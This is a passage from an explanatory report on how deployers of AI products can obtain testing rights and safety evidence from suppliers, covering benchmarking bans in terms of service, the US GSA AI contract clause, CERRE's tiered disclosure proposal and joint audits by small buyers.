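Some suppliers restrict testing in their standard terms, so a customer may not notice the refusal. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers restricted benchmarking in August 2026. Only Cohere bans it explicitly, while the other five rely on broad clauses against competing with them. Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 have neither kind of restriction.

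The scorecard treats both kinds of restriction the same because either can discourage an evaluator, but the difference matters to a deployer. A safety test could breach a contract that has an explicit ban, even if the test has nothing to do with competition. If the contract has a competition clause instead, a hospital can argue that it isn't competing with anyone, and a court might read the wording more narrowly than the scorecard does.

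A company can publish a lot of information without welcoming outside tests. Cohere had the highest percentage score on the scorecard, 62.9%, just ahead of OpenAI.

Providers have some legitimate reasons for these terms. A rival could copy a model by sending it many queries, and a badly designed benchmark can unfairly damage a product's reputation. But the terms also let providers influence who checks their claims. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist firm rules on disclosing changes, because such rules would increase their costs, expose them to audits and make it harder to change models without telling anyone.

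One proposal is a safe harbour that would legally protect people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Similar protections exist in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblowing.

The condition about commercial purposes could exclude many deployers. A hospital checking its assistant might count as an auditor, but a bank comparing two products before a purchase probably has a commercial purpose. A more helpful safe harbour would also cover customers testing products they use or are considering. Until one exists, deployers need permission to test in their contracts.

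### What the US government asked for

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 shows what a very large buyer can obtain. The March draft required contractors to make reasonable efforts to let the government try a new model alongside the old one before the old one was replaced. Contractors also had to report any change that materially weakened safeguards or made answers less truthful, and explain how they had evaluated the change.

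Contractors had to provide, on request, existing documents about how the system worked, its known biases and limitations, its performance, and how they tested for political bias. They also had to provide any other information the government needed to monitor the system. GSA promised confidentiality but made no exception for trade secrets.

Contractors objected strongly, particularly to the clause's broad scope. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) also notes that GSA bypassed the usual rulemaking process and left very little time for comments. GSA extended the comment deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

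GSA conceded a lot in its June draft. The draft stated that contractors did not have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. It applied only where a language model processed government data, and it exempted models built into common products such as word processors. GSA also dropped its demand for a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and replaced a ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models.

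But the June draft also created separate duties for four kinds of company in the supply chain. These duties could reach companies that had not signed the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). PSC, a trade association for government contractors, called the arrangement unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked GSA to phase the rules in (PSC, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the political-neutrality rules (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

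GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a policy GSA can apply before completing formal rulemaking, so the wording may still change after another round of public comments.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a model | Reasonable efforts to provide both models together for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | Same periods, with an exception when another company controls the retirement |
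| Weaker safeguards or less truthful answers | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | Same |
| The government's own tests | At any time, on the system as its staff use it; the contractor must provide the tools | The right remains; the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools |
| Suspending the system | Until the contractor resolves the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | No limit | At most 25% of the affected order |
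| Other companies in the supply chain | The contractor answers for all of them | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |

The terms on model changes and testing, which matter most to a deployer, barely changed. GSA was clearly willing to compromise, since it had made major concessions to contractors on licensing and foreign AI. This suggests that suppliers can accept having to give notice of changes and let customers run their own tests, at least when the customer is as large as the US government.

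As Zava notes, the clause's seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice may arrive after the new version is in use. A contractor that doesn't test its updates may never identify a problem to report. A private deployer should require both testing and notice before the change.

It is less clear whether suppliers can refuse to provide documentation. According to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to political neutrality on request. Neither Will's nor Zava's account of the final text mentions the trade-secrets exception, so a supplier should check the clause before relying on that exception.

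The final clause also overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A contractor therefore can't use a benchmarking ban in its terms to stop the government's tests. A small deployer can ask for the same rule in its contract.

### Public, confidential and regulator-only evidence

Another way to resolve disputes over secrecy is to decide in advance who may see each kind of evidence. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, has proposed this for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, which protects trade secrets but leaves the details open. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) summarises the plan, and Schnurr sets it out in full.

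| Who sees it | Schnurr's examples | How it could work for a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Purpose, main functions and general operation, with the version they describe | A page on the supplier's website for each release |
| The customer, in confidence | Performance and testing procedures | Most of the evidence file |
| A regulator or trusted third party | Internal procedures, sources of data and security vulnerabilities | Training logs, discarded results and unrepaired attacks |

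Public documents save suppliers from answering the same question many times. Schnurr also distinguishes between information the supplier should volunteer and information the customer should request. A supplier has to tell customers about an update, because they may not know that anything has changed, while a customer has to ask about its own unusual uses, which the supplier may not know about.

The most restricted category needs careful limits. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this category, because suppliers owe the information to the company that builds the high-risk system, and sending it to a regulator instead would change who is entitled to it. The parties can agree by contract to use a trusted third party, which is also more practical for products like the hospital's assistant that may have no AI regulator checking them. The third party should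 give the deployer a conclusion it can use, such as whether any attack that hasn't been fixed could change a dose.

Information about data sources also doesn't always belong in the most restricted category. A vendor's client names may be confidential, but the kinds of hospital and the years the data covers usually aren't.

CERRE's corporate members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, discussed the drafts with regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups, but CERRE states that they aren't responsible for the paper's contents. Their involvement doesn't make the proposal wrong, but suppliers would benefit if more evidence went to regulators and less to customers. A deployer should therefore ask for a specific reason before accepting that it can't see a piece of evidence.

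### What a small buyer can do

A single clinic can't negotiate like GSA, but it can join other customers. If twelve hospitals use the same assistant, they can send the vendor one list of questions and ask for one reply. This saves the vendor work, which removes much of the objection about cost, and a vendor that refuses could lose several contracts at once. Companies that compete with each other, such as banks, should limit these discussions to safety evidence and avoid prices, because competition law may apply.

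They can also share an audit. If an outside evaluation costs $60,000, twelve hospitals would pay $5,000 each. They should agree beforehand who chooses the evaluator and what later customers will pay to see the report. The audit covers only what the hospitals have in common, so if the vendor gives each hospital a different model or system prompt, each hospital still needs some tests of its own.

Deployers have the most influence before they sign a contract and when it is due for renewal. Zava recommends that private buyers borrow the structure of GSA's clause and check that each promised right works in practice. During a trial, for example, the deployer can run its own tests on the live service and ask to see a sample record of deleted data. It can also ask whether the supplier sells to US federal agencies, because a supplier that already gives the government notice of changes and access for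 testing would find it hard to call the same terms impossible.

Comparing several suppliers is a good way to test an excuse. If two vendors provide results for the tuned model and a third calls them a trade secret, the third is probably protecting something other than its methods. When comparing prices, the deployer should also include the cost of any tests needed to replace missing evidence. A $90,000 product that needs $20,000 of testing costs more than a $100,000 product with a full evidence file.

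Sometimes no supplier will provide enough evidence. The deployer can then limit the product to work where mistakes do little harm, use an unmodified model that has better published evidence, or buy nothing. The hospital can wait because its doctors already write discharge summaries.

| Objection | Strength | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets in data and training methods | Strong for datasets, scripts and code; weak for test results | A data summary, a plain description of the method and confidential results |
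| Personal or client data | Very strong for real records; weak for tests of the finished model | Invented examples, and a count of how often the model repeats its training data |
| Only the base-model developer has the evidence | Strong for the original training; weak for behaviour | The supplier's own tests of both models, and the developer's replies to its questions |
| Test questions could leak | Strong for the full set; weak for a sample | The same 50 random questions for every customer, with topics and scores for the rest |
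| Failure details could help attackers | Very strong until the fault is fixed; weak for ordinary errors | The type of attack, its success rate, temporary protection and a deadline for full details |
| Results could become a warranty or proof of knowledge | Moderate | A warranty that the report is accurate, time to correct faults and a cap on liability |
| Small suppliers can't afford it | Strong for custom requests; weak for the basic file | One file per release, shared audits and payment for extra tests |
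| The terms restrict benchmarking | Weak against customers testing their own product | Written permission for safety tests, with a ban on using them to copy the model |
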